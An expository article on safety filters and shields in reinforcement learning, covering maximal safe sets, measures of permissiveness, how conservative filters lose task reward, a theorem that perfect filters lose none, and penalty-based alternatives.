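# Permissiveness of shields and the task reward lost to conservative safety filters

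## What a safety filter does and where reward can be lost

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. In some settings, such as driving or flying a drone between buildings, even one bad trial is unacceptable. A safety filter, which is separate from the learned program, checks every action the agent proposes and replaces any that could lead to failure. Researchers usually call it a shield when they work with finite models, which list a system's states and the possible moves between them, and a filter when they control robots and other continuous systems.

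Safety filters are often thought to reduce performance because cautious ones also block harmless actions. The agent may then earn less reward than it could, see less of its environment while it learns, or get stuck. Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter that allows every safe action does not reduce the return an agent can eventually reach. Other researchers prefer to train the agent itself to be safe, using penalties or a limited budget of violations, because they think such an agent can operate closer to the safety limit. Still others would let the filter accept a small, bounded risk.

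### Returns, policies and failures

The usual model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted, and a reward for every step. The next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever came before. A policy is a rule for acting: it assigns to each state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. The return is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

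$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Safety is a separate requirement, defined by a failure set of states that the system must never enter, such as a collision or an overflowing tank. Oh and colleagues require the agent to stay out of this set forever with probability one. The safe optimum is the highest expected return of any policy that meets this requirement. Constrained training, the main alternative, instead caps the expected amount of violation, which Oh and colleagues point out still allows a rare catastrophe on a single run.

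### Before the choice or after it

A safety filter, or shield, can act before or after the agent chooses an action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls these two designs preemptive and post-posed. A preemptive shield removes unsafe actions from the available list at each step, so the agent has fewer actions to choose from in some states. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen, leaving it unchanged if it is safe and replacing it with a safe one if it is not.

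Whether it is easier to install a shield before or after the agent's choice depends on the learning algorithm. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. A shield before the choice is simple to add to these. For algorithms without such a version, it is easier to overwrite the agent's choice, which works even on an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy.

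When a shield overwrites an action, there are two actions, the one the agent proposed and the one the system carried out, but only one reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the proposed action or crediting it with the reward the replacement earned. With crediting, the agent never has to learn that the action was unsafe, and its final policy may well include unsafe proposals. Under either rule, the shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

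If no action in the ranking is safe, the shield picks the action itself. The construction lets this be any safe action, "arbitrary but fixed". In continuous control, the replacement typically comes from a backup policy, for example one that brakes to a stop. A backup policy is designed only to keep the system safe, without regard to the task.

### Building a shield for a finite model

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the central difficulty with a car heading for a cliff. Falling is the failure state, but a shield that intervened only at the edge would be too late, because the car has to start slowing down long before that. The shield must therefore keep the car out of every state from which it can no longer avoid the fall.

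To find those states, they treat the environment as an opponent in a game. The environment picks what happens next from the outcomes the model allows, and the system picks the action. The system wins if play never reaches an unsafe state. This worst-case analysis requires knowing which events the model allows, such as a gust of wind, but not how likely they are.

The algorithm solves the game by working backwards from failure. It starts with a set of dangerous states that contains only the failure states. It then adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a response that leads into the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. In the survey's example of a delivery drone, one cell of the map lies beside a building, and the wind may push the drone into the wall whether it flies north or east. The cell therefore belongs in the dangerous set, although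 a drone there has not yet hit anything. The running time grows linearly with the size of the game.

The states that remain form the winning region. From each of them, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in the region whatever the environment does, so it can stay there forever. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the agent in the region. Control theorists call such a region a controlled invariant set, and the largest one that contains no failure state is the maximal safe set.

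Alshiekh and colleagues work this through for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. To spare the valve, each new setting must last at least three seconds. The game built from these rules has 602 states, most of them winning. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at full inflow add 6 litres, enough to bring 94 litres to 100. When the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level is back to 4 litres, since three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3.

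For a shield, "safe" means safe under every behaviour its model allows. Suppose the tank's level is 95 litres and water is flowing in and out at 1 litre a second. Opening the valve would do no harm, but the shield blocks it because the model allows an inflow of 2 and an outflow of 0. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible given the model. For every action the shield blocks, there is some environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which that action creates a chance of failure that no later choice can remove. If the model is coarse, such a shield can still block many actions that are safe in the actual plant, which the literature calls conservatism.

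### Why one filter is the most permissive

A filter's permissiveness is how much of the agent's behavior it leaves unchanged. When the requirement is that failure must never happen, there is a single most permissive filter, so a designer never has to choose between, say, one that lets a robot pass an obstacle on the left and an equally good one that lets it pass on the right.

If two controlled invariant sets contain no failure state, their union is also controlled invariant and contains no failure state. Each state in the union belongs to at least one of the two sets, and some action keeps the system in that set, and so in the union, whatever the environment does. By the same argument, the union of all such sets is controlled invariant, and it contains every other such set. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) arrives at a unique maximal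 set this way.

The same goes for the filters. A filter that allows every action allowed by either of two safe filters is also safe, because each such action leads to a state where at least one of the two still allows a safe action. The robot may pass on the left or on the right, and may switch between them halfway as long as it stays in the merged set.

The idea is older than reinforcement learning. In *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, Wonham and Ramadge found the largest controllable part of a desired behaviour by starting with all of it and removing parts until nothing more had to be removed. In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz proved that every safety game has a largest winning strategy, which allows every move that stays in the winning set and needs no memory of past moves. According to the 2025 thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, the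 time needed to compute this strategy is at most proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

Such a filter may need to forbid very little. In a small graph from Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, play must never reach a vertex f, and the vertices a, b, c and d are winning. The filter forbids only the move from d to e, so it still allows every policy that was already safe.

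For continuous systems, Oh and colleagues define a perfect filter as one that, at every state of the maximal safe set, always outputs a safe action and leaves an action unchanged if it is already safe. Such a maximally permissive filter therefore prevents every failure and never alters a policy that is already safe.

Bernet and colleagues proved a converse: a game with a largest winning strategy is essentially a safety game. There is no longer a single largest strategy once the requirement includes progress, such as eventually reaching a goal, because an agent may postpone the goal any finite number of times but not forever. The merging argument also fails once a filter may tolerate some probability of failure, because two risky choices can each be acceptable but together exceed the tolerated probability.

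### A vehicle and a wall

A vehicle approaching a wall makes these definitions exact, and later sections use the same example. The vehicle is at distance $d$ from the wall and moving at speed $v$. Its brakes can slow it by at most $b$, and failure means reaching the wall at any speed above zero. Whether a state is safe therefore depends on speed as well as distance. Derajić (2026) notes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a robot may be well clear of an obstacle and still be moving too fast to avoid it.

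At full braking the vehicle needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop, a formula that *Analytical Construction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Simultaneous State and Input Constraints* (2024) gives for a particle that moves towards a barrier under a limited force. The state is safe only if that distance fits in front of the wall:

$$v \le \sqrt{2bd}$$

With $b = 1$, the limit is 1 at $d = 0.5$, 2 at $d = 2$, and 0.5 at $d = 0.125$.

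This condition describes the maximal safe set. Under full braking, $v^2 - 2bd$ stays constant because $v^2$ and $2bd$ fall at the same rate. A vehicle exactly at the limit therefore stops just as it touches the wall, and full braking also keeps every other state in the set safe. With weaker braking, $v^2 - 2bd$ grows. So if it is ever positive, it stays positive under any policy until $d$ reaches zero, and the vehicle hits the wall while still moving.

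A safe set for a vehicle approaching a wall must account for its stopping distance. Being on the correct side of the wall is not enough, because a vehicle right at the boundary that is still moving forward satisfies that rule but cannot avoid breaking it a moment later. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) makes this point with nearly the same example.

A perfect filter rarely restricts the vehicle. At $d = 0.5$ and a speed of 0.6, it would let the vehicle speed up, coast or brake. At a speed of 1, it would allow only full braking. A filter that capped the speed at 0.7 at the same $d$ would also be safe, but conservative. Few real systems have such a simple formula for the maximal safe set. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes computing this set as difficult for nonlinear systems with limited inputs, and a designer who cannot compute it has to use a smaller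 one.

### Two measures of permissiveness

One of the two established ways to compare filters is by inclusion. Bernet and colleagues call one strategy at least as permissive as another if it allows every course of play that the other allows. For filters, this means comparing the sets of policies they never alter. By this test, the perfect filter on the vehicle is more permissive than the one capped at 0.7, because every policy that stays under 0.7 also stays under 1.

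Inclusion often cannot rank two filters. For example, a filter that permits only the left-hand route and one that permits only the right-hand route are not comparable. For requirements richer than plain safety, there may also be no most permissive strategy. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) therefore measures permissiveness with a number. It gives each move a weight, which is the penalty for blocking it. It adds up the weights of the moves a strategy blocks at each step and takes the long-run average per step. The strategy's penalty is the worst such average over all the plays it permits, and a lower penalty means a more permissive strategy. If every weight is 1, the penalty is the worst-case average number of moves blocked per step. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) extends penalties of this kind to probabilistic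 systems.

Neither measures reward, but inclusion comes closer. If filter A leaves alone every policy that filter B leaves alone, the best return available under A is at least as high as under B, because an agent under A can copy the best policy that B permits. Inclusion does not determine how much higher it is, and the difference may be zero.

The average number of safe actions a filter blocks doesn't even show which of two filters loses more reward. Suppose a robot carries parcels down one of ten safe corridors, nine of them long and one short. A filter that blocks the nine long corridors gets a penalty of nine each time the robot chooses, though the robot loses no time. If the filter blocks only the short corridor, the penalty is one, but every trip takes longer. A designer could give the short corridor a heavy weight, but that takes knowledge of the task, and a main purpose of a filter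 is to keep safety separate from the task.

There is some evidence that more permissive filters lose less task reward in practice. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) compared three learned filters in a camera-based robot navigation task. They measured conservatism as the share of safe actions each filter refused, and calibrated all three to the same bound on the chance of accepting an unsafe action. The filter that refused the fewest safe actions also let the planner reach the most goals. The study covered only one task, three filters and one fixed planner, so it doesn't show how widely this result holds.

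In an experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, however, reward differed between robots whose shields were equally permissive. Each robot had to visit two coloured regions in a grid world of 15 by 9 cells while avoiding the walls and a moving opponent. All the shields were built from the same specification, so they allowed the same actions. Among the shielded robots, only the one that ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty for corrected ones found the optimal path. Those that proposed a single action or were penalised for corrections learned a worse route.

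### Four sources of lost reward

Results like this make it useful to split the shortfall of a filtered agent into parts. Call the unconstrained optimum $J^*$, the highest expected return when failure does not matter, and the safe optimum $J_{\text{safe}}$. Let $J_F$ be the best return of any policy that the filter in question never alters, and $J_{\text{agent}}$ what the filtered agent actually earns. One more quantity separates bad replacements from bad learning: let $J_R$ be the return of the same agent if, at each refusal, the best allowed action took the place of the refused one. Then, for an agent that starts from a state the filter regards as safe,

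$$J^* - J_{\text{agent}} = (J^* - J_{\text{safe}}) + (J_{\text{safe}} - J_F) + (J_F - J_R) + (J_R - J_{\text{agent}})$$

and none of the four brackets can be negative.

Suppose the vehicle earns a single reward, equal to its speed as it passes a marker 0.5 from the wall, and its motor could get it there at a speed of 1.5. The braking limit at that point is 1, so the safety requirement reduces the maximum reward by 0.5, with or without a filter. Any policy that earns more than 1 has violated the requirement, however it was trained. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the same kind of loss in a drone demonstration. A shield that allows no risk of collision in the wind makes the drone take a longer route around a building, which lowers its final reward. The zero-risk requirement causes this loss, so a better shield that enforced the same requirement would not recover it.

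Now suppose the filter assumes that the brakes deliver only 0.5 instead of 1. Its limit at the marker drops to the square root of 0.5, about 0.71, so another 0.29 is lost because the safe set is too small. Suppose also that the agent accelerates too late on a stretch where the filter never intervenes, so that even with ideal replacements it would pass the marker at 0.6. Imperfect learning therefore loses 0.11. Finally, suppose the filter brakes hard whenever the agent proposes too much speed, although slight braking would be enough, and the vehicle passes at 0.4. Poor replacement actions lose this last 0.2. The total loss is 1.1, and nearly half of it has nothing to do with the filter.

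Only the reward lost to a small safe set, poor replacements and imperfect learning can be attributed to a filter, and the learning loss only in part, because an agent without a filter also learns imperfectly. A filter can even improve learning, as in several of the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, where the shielded agents learned faster. The losses also affect each other. When a filter maps many refused actions to a single safe one, the learner cannot tell the refused actions apart, and a flaw in the replacement rule then appears as a failure to learn.

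A simple comparison of filtered and unfiltered return combines all of these losses. If the unfiltered agent sometimes fails and its score does not reflect the failures, the comparison also attributes to the filter the reward that any safe agent would have to give up.

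## The case that a permissive enough filter costs nothing

A filter can lower an agent's reward because its safe set is too small, because its replacement actions are poor, or because it makes learning harder. Oh and colleagues argue that a filter can avoid all three losses in the long run. If it allows every safe action and stays on while the agent trains, then enough training brings the agent arbitrarily close to the safe optimum. They say it is a "common misconception" that filtering limits what a policy can earn. They released the argument in October 2025, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI published it in its proceedings in July 2026.

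One work cited for this misconception, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020), makes a narrower claim. It studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose a robot can drive at any speed from 0 to 10, and speeds above 6 are unsafe. Driving at 9 would earn 10 points. Driving at 6 would earn 1, because the robot would arrive just as a door closes, and driving at 2 would earn 5, because the door would have reopened by then. An agent that learned without the filter proposes 9, the filter changes this to 6, and the robot earns 1 instead of the 5 it could have earned.

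Gros and colleagues concluded that the filtered policy is in general not optimal if the learning algorithm ignores the filter. For agents that estimate the long-run value of each action, they proposed choosing the best safe action, instead of choosing the best action overall and correcting it afterwards. For algorithms that adjust the policy directly, they derived a correction to the update. They did not measure how much reward the uncorrected method loses. Their view is compatible with that of Oh and colleagues, who also require the filter during learning.

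### Making the filter part of the environment

Oh and colleagues call their model a safety-critical Markov decision process. It is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the probability of ever entering the failure set must be zero. This is the extreme case of training under a cost budget.

Let $\Omega^*$ be the maximal safe set. An action taken in a state in $\Omega^*$ is safe if every state that could follow it, however unlikely, is also in $\Omega^*$.

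A policy that takes only safe actions never leaves $\Omega^*$ and so never fails. Oh and colleagues also prove that a policy that takes an unsafe action in some state of $\Omega^*$ has a positive chance of failing from there. The unsafe action may lead out of the set, and no policy can guarantee safety from outside it. Otherwise, adding the states from which a policy could guarantee safety would make a safe set larger than $\Omega^*$, which is already the largest. The safe policies are therefore exactly those that choose safe actions everywhere in $\Omega^*$.

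A perfect filter $\phi$ maps a proposed action $a$ in state $s$ to $\phi(s,a)$, which is $a$ itself if $a$ is safe. If $a$ is unsafe, the definition allows any safe action to replace it, so a perfect filter may brake hard where a slight correction would be enough.

The next step is to treat the filter as part of the environment. In the filtered process the agent may propose anything, and the environment applies the filter before it responds:

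$$P_\phi(\cdot \mid s,a) = P(\cdot \mid s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a))$$

where $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state and $r$ the reward. For the learning algorithm this is an ordinary decision process in which no action can cause a failure. In the example of the vehicle and the wall, pressing the accelerator at the speed limit slows the vehicle down, as if that were simply what the pedal does there. The agent needs no information about the filter and no penalty for triggering it.

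### The theorem and its proof

The theorem of Oh and colleagues covers safety during training, convergence and the final return. The safety claim follows directly from the definitions. If every training episode starts in $\Omega^*$, the system stays there at every step, regardless of the algorithm or how bad its proposals are.

The convergence claim is that any algorithm that converges on decision processes with fixed rules, discounting and bounded rewards still converges when a filter is added to the process. The filter does not change over time, so the filtered process also has these properties, and the original convergence proof applies to it. The proof's other conditions must also hold in the filtered process, for example that the agent tries the available actions often enough.

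The optimality claim is that if a policy's return in the filtered process is within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible there, the policy never fails when run through the same filter, and its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the safe optimum.

The filter turns whatever the agent proposes into the behaviour of a safe policy, so the best filtered return is at most the safe optimum. It also leaves every safe policy unchanged, with the same return as without the filter, so the best filtered return is at least the safe optimum, and the two are equal.

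Oh and colleagues put this in terms of the Bellman equation, which defines the value $V(s)$ of a state as the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. For the filtered process it reads

$$V(s) = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)] \big\}$$

and for the safety-critical process

$$V(s) = \sup_{b \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \big\{ r(s,b) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,b] \big\}$$

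where $\mathcal{A}$ contains all actions, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ only the safe ones, and $s'$ is the next state. As $a$ runs through all possible proposals, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the safe actions. It never produces anything else, and it reaches each safe action at least once, because each one maps to itself. The two right-hand sides are therefore the same. Discounting guarantees that such an equation has only one bounded solution, so both processes assign the same optimal value to every state in $\Omega^*$.

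The learned policy carries out the same actions and earns the same rewards in the filtered process as it does when paired with the filter in the real one. If the safe optimum is 100 and the learned policy is within 2 of the best filtered return, it earns at least 98 without ever failing.

In the earlier breakdown of lost reward, the loss from a small safe set is then zero, and the losses from poor replacements and imperfect learning together shrink to $\varepsilon$. The gap between the unconstrained optimum and the safe optimum remains.

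The theorem holds whichever replacement the filter uses because the agent learns to avoid being corrected. In the example of the robot and the closing door, suppose the filter is on during training. Proposing 9 earns 1 point and proposing 2 earns 5, so an agent that explores enough ends up proposing 2. The poor replacement lowers the reward only until the agent learns this.

For a single task, the proof requires only that the filter's outputs be safe and that it leave at least one optimal safe policy unchanged, so the filter need not be perfect. The filter that blocks nine long corridors and leaves the short one open meets both conditions. But to check the second condition, a designer would have to know an optimal safe policy in advance.

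A filter meant for every possible task has to let every safe action through. If the filter always blocks some safe action in some state, the filtered agent earns nothing on a task that rewards only that action in that state. The perfect filter lets every safe action through, which supports Oh and colleagues' recommendation to build the filter once and reuse it for any number of tasks, as long as the system's dynamics and the failure set stay the same.

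### An earlier result for finite models

Oh and colleagues present theirs as the first proof that safety and performance separate completely. Castellano, Min and colleagues had already proved a similar result for finite models in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021). In their model, the agent receives a damage signal at each step, and a safe policy is one that never produces damage. They add a term to the return that is zero if no damage occurs and minus infinity if it does. The value of any policy then splits into its ordinary return and a barrier term, and the agent can learn the barrier without using the reward. When combined with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, the method converges to the safe optimum with probability one.

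The later theorem extends to continuous states and any convergent algorithm. It also assumes a finished filter, so the agent never fails during training. The agent of Castellano and colleagues has to find the unsafe actions by causing damage, although the expected number of times it takes one is finite.

Castellano and colleagues also suggest keeping the two problems apart because safety may be easier to learn. A single failure is enough to rule out an action, while ranking the remaining actions by reward takes precise estimates. Their bound on the samples needed to find all unsafe actions grows as the model gets larger and as its rarest transition gets less likely. The bound for finding a nearly optimal policy also grows with the precision required and with how far ahead the agent must look.

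### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. Their agent was a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, it earned reward for approaching a fixed target inside a walled square, with a bonus on arrival, and had to avoid the wall and four pillars. In the Circle task, it earned more reward for driving faster around a circle and keeping closer to its outline, and had to stay within the walls.

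The car's sensors supply 72 numbers at each step in Goal and 40 in Circle. Exact methods for computing the maximal safe set stop working beyond about six dimensions, so Oh and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate it. The networks consisted of a backup policy and a safety value function, which estimates whether the car can still avoid failure. They then built two filters:

- The value-based filter consults the safety value function and hands over to the backup policy when it rates the proposed action as unsafe.
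- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy. It allows the action if the car comes almost to a standstill in that time. A stationary car can stay where it is forever, so every action that passes has a safe continuation.

The two baselines had no filter. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) maximizes return under a cost budget. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a general-purpose algorithm whose only safety signal here was that the first violation ended the episode, cutting off all later reward. The filtered agents were also trained with SAC, so the cleanest comparison is between SAC with and without the filter. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. Oh and colleagues plot the returns and violations as curves and rank the methods in words, but don't list the numerical values.

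| Method | Return on Goal | Violations on Goal | Return on Circle | Violations on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based filter | Level with the value-based filter | None | Highest | None |
| SAC with value-based filter | Level with the rollout-based filter | Some, fewer than either baseline | Below the rollout-based filter | Some, fewer than either baseline |
| SAC without a filter | No higher than with a filter | Second most | About level with the value-based filter | Most |
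| CPO | Much lower; caught up when run to convergence | Most | Very low; after convergence, about level with unfiltered SAC | Second most |

Filtering did not reduce SAC's return on either task, and the rollout-based filter increased it on Circle. One would expect no loss from the theorem, but the gain on Circle goes beyond that.

The comparison with CPO is less informative. CPO learns only from fresh data, whereas SAC reuses stored experience, and CPO's networks had 64 units per layer against 256 for SAC. CPO's low return after 100,000 steps may therefore reflect slow learning more than reward lost to the constraint. CPO caught up on Goal once Oh and colleagues trained it to convergence, which supports this explanation.

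Two choices in the set-up favour the filters. First, the safety networks trained beforehand for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as long as the task training, and the violation counts cover only the task training. In this experiment, safety took far more data to learn than the task did, whereas the bounds of Castellano and colleagues suggest the opposite for finite models. Second, Oh and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for the value-based filter on each task and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations. A designer who has to fix the threshold before seeing the results could do worse.

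### What happens when the filter arrives only after training

The recipe requires the same filter in training and in use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the two filters differ. The group, which includes three of the theorem's authors, extended the result to games between two robots. If both players have perfect filters and neither can do better by changing strategy in the filtered game, then neither can do better by switching to another safe strategy. As before, a better safe strategy would pass through the filter unaltered, so it would have been better in the filtered game as well.

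Wu and colleagues simulated games in which four-legged robots compete to reach a touchdown line, and a robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. They trained policies without a filter by four methods, then added a learned filter only for the matches. In the game where both robots attack, the filter raised the share of matches without a violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but no win rate changed by more than 7.4 points.

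In the game with one attacker and one defender, three of the four win rates fell. Policies whose only safety training was ending episodes at a violation dropped from 68.1% to 46.0%. Policies that had trained with the filter won 77.5%. Wu and colleagues explain that the other policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play. The drop in win rate is the loss that Gros and colleagues warned about.

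### Filters that are only nearly perfect

Oh and colleagues write of a "sufficiently permissive" filter in their abstract, but their theorem requires a perfect one, and neither filter in their experiments is perfect. The value-based filter let some violations through. The rollout-based filter blocks any action after which its backup policy cannot stop the car in 100 steps, even if a better controller could have kept the car safe. Oh and colleagues argue that approximate filters can still match or surpass the baselines in practice.

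Their own results support this only in part. On Circle, the car with the rollout-based filter never failed and got a clearly higher return than the car with the value-based filter. The safe optimum is therefore at least as high as the rollout-based result, and the agent with the value-based filter had stopped improving below it. That agent's return matched unfiltered SAC's, but unfiltered SAC had also fallen short of the safe optimum. Comparing filtered agents with learned baselines cannot show how close either comes to the safe optimum, which nobody computed for these tasks.

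The evidence is also limited to twenty training runs with a filter, on one simulated car and two tasks with fixed layouts. The car is an easy case because stopping makes it safe. An aeroplane in flight cannot stop, so a designer would need some other state or manoeuvre in which it can stay safe indefinitely.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, apply the theorem to a humanoid robot's filter and note that it gives no guarantee for the learned, approximate version. Wu and colleagues list guarantees for imperfect filters as an open problem.

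A designer can at least specify how far a filter is from the least restrictive one. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a filter that overrides an action only when a safe continuation is unlikely to exist. A single parameter sets how unlikely it must be, and setting that parameter to zero gives the least restrictive filter.

Such a measure does not by itself bound the loss of reward, as the corridor example showed, but a measure in units of reward does. Suppose that in every state the filter allows some safe action whose long-run value is at most $\kappa$ below that of the best safe action. The best return under the filter is then at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ below the safe optimum. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, the loss is at most 1. But to check this condition, the designer would have to know the value of each action in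 the task.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem also needs a nonempty maximal safe set, which some models lack. If the wind acting on a drone follows a normal distribution, for example, gusts of any strength are possible, so any action might end with the drone hitting a wall. No policy is then safe with probability one, and the theorem does not apply. Oh and colleagues consider disturbances that are unknown but bounded, as engineers often assume.

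When disturbances are bounded, the theorem's measure of lost reward depends partly on the bound the designer chooses. A vehicle filter whose model understates the vehicle's braking ability, as in the earlier example, can be perfect for that model and lose nothing by this measure, even though the real vehicle drives slower than it safely could. The theorem therefore leaves open how much conservatism comes from the model. A later section covers how much reward is lost when the safe set is smaller.

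The agent must also start inside the maximal safe set. This condition is mild in a simulator but matters more for a robot that someone may push, because a push stronger than the model allows can put the robot in a state from which no action is certain to prevent failure. The definition of a perfect filter does not cover such states.

The theorem holds only in the limit of training, and Oh and colleagues leave the rate of convergence to future work. Learning could be slow, for example, if the agent cannot tell refused actions apart, a problem that Markgraf et al. analyse as "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Action Projection*.

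An algorithm can converge to a mediocre policy in the filtered process, and the theorem then guarantees only that the executed policy is no worse than that one. The convergence proofs that Oh and colleagues cite do not cover the large neural networks in their experiments, so the evidence for good results with such networks is empirical.

Finally, the theorem measures loss against the best policy that never fails. Engineers often ask something else, namely how much an existing controller will lose when they add a filter to it. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives a bound for that case:

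$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma\, m \sqrt{2D}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here the loss is the return of the original policy minus that of the filtered one, $m$ is the most that a single action can gain or lose compared with the policy's average behaviour, and $D$ limits how much the filter may change the policy's choice of actions in any state. The guarantee is weak when the agent looks far ahead. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $m = 1$ and $D = 0.01$, the permitted loss is about 1,400, although an agent that earns between 0 and 1 per step can collect at most 100.

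The choice of baseline also matters when designers compare filters with penalties and cost budgets. An agent with a positive cost budget may fail occasionally and get more reward than any policy that never fails. The theorem shows only that a perfect filter loses no reward compared with the best policy that never fails. It does not settle whether designers should require zero failures, or whether an agent could learn to meet that requirement just as well without a filter.

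## The case for learning safety through penalties and cost budgets

Oh and colleagues' theorem assumes a perfect filter, which few designers have. Building one requires a model of the system, a bound on every disturbance and the maximal safe set. Many researchers instead put safety into the training objective. The agent then needs only a signal when a failure or lesser harm occurs, and it learns to avoid harm the same way it learns the task. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed training under cost limits as the standard formalism for safe exploration and released the Safety Gym tasks to measure progress.

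Learned safety has other advantages besides not needing a model. A filter checks one action at a time without regard to the task, so it may brake hard at the last moment as the agent approaches the wall. An agent that has learned how much late braking reduces its reward can slow down earlier or take another route. An agent that trains under a filter can learn this too.

A learner also doesn't depend on a pessimistic model. A filter that underestimates the vehicle's brakes, as in the earlier example, rules out speeds that are safe. An agent that trains on the real vehicle can learn how well it brakes and use the full range of speeds that the requirement allows.

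The drawback is that the agent has to commit violations to learn from them. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) therefore recommends penalties for exploration in simulation and for violations from which the system can recover, such as briefly exceeding a speed limit. Where a single violation would be catastrophic, it recommends hard constraints, which require accurate models and some tolerance for conservatism.

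### A fixed penalty

The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the system fails:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(r_t - p\,c_t)\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 at the step on which the system enters the failure set and 0 otherwise, and $p$ is the penalty. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise this sum, because the penalty is simply part of the reward. The cost can also be graded. Zhang and colleagues describe a version in which it is proportional to how far the system has gone past the safety limit.

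Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe route, which has a reward of 10 per trip and never fails, or a shortcut, which has an average reward of 15 and fails on 2% of trips. With a penalty of $p$ for each failure, the shortcut is worth $15 - 0.02p$. At $p = 100$ that is 13, so the robot takes the shortcut. At $p = 300$ it is 9, so the robot takes the safe route. The two are equal at $p = 250$, which is the extra reward of 5 divided by the extra failure probability of 0.02.

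The threshold penalty doesn't depend on how bad a failure is. If the shortcut's reward were 20, the penalty would have to exceed 500. If the reward were 15 but the shortcut failed only once in a thousand trips, the penalty would have to exceed 5,000. A designer therefore can't calculate the right penalty in advance without knowing the rewards and risks of every route.

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) generalise this ratio to tasks that end in either a goal or a failure. Their penalty is the largest possible difference in return between two policies, divided by the smallest difference that the choice of policy makes to the chance of ending safely. They prove that with any larger penalty, the optimal policy has the lowest possible chance of failure, whatever the task's rewards.

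### When a finite penalty prevents every failure

If the lowest possible chance of failure is zero, an agent trained with a large enough penalty can in principle be as safe as one trained under a perfect filter and have the same highest possible return. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Safe Value Functions* for deterministic systems, in which each action has exactly one outcome. Their main assumption is that the system can put off failure for only a limited time once it has left the maximal safe set. There is then a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure from every state in the set and earns the highest return possible without failing.

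*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a similar argument, which is easy to follow in full. Let the reward per step lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and suppose that a system that fails stays failed and pays $C$ at every later step. Suppose also that an unsafe action leads to failure within $H$ steps at most. The best that can follow an unsafe action is $H$ steps at the top reward and then the charge forever. The worst that a careful agent can get after a safe action is the lowest reward forever. The safe action is therefore always better if

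$$\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 0.11 per step is enough if failure follows within 10 steps. The penalty must exceed 1.7 if failure can take 100 steps, and 151 if it can take 500. The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay because discounting reduces the weight of a distant failure.

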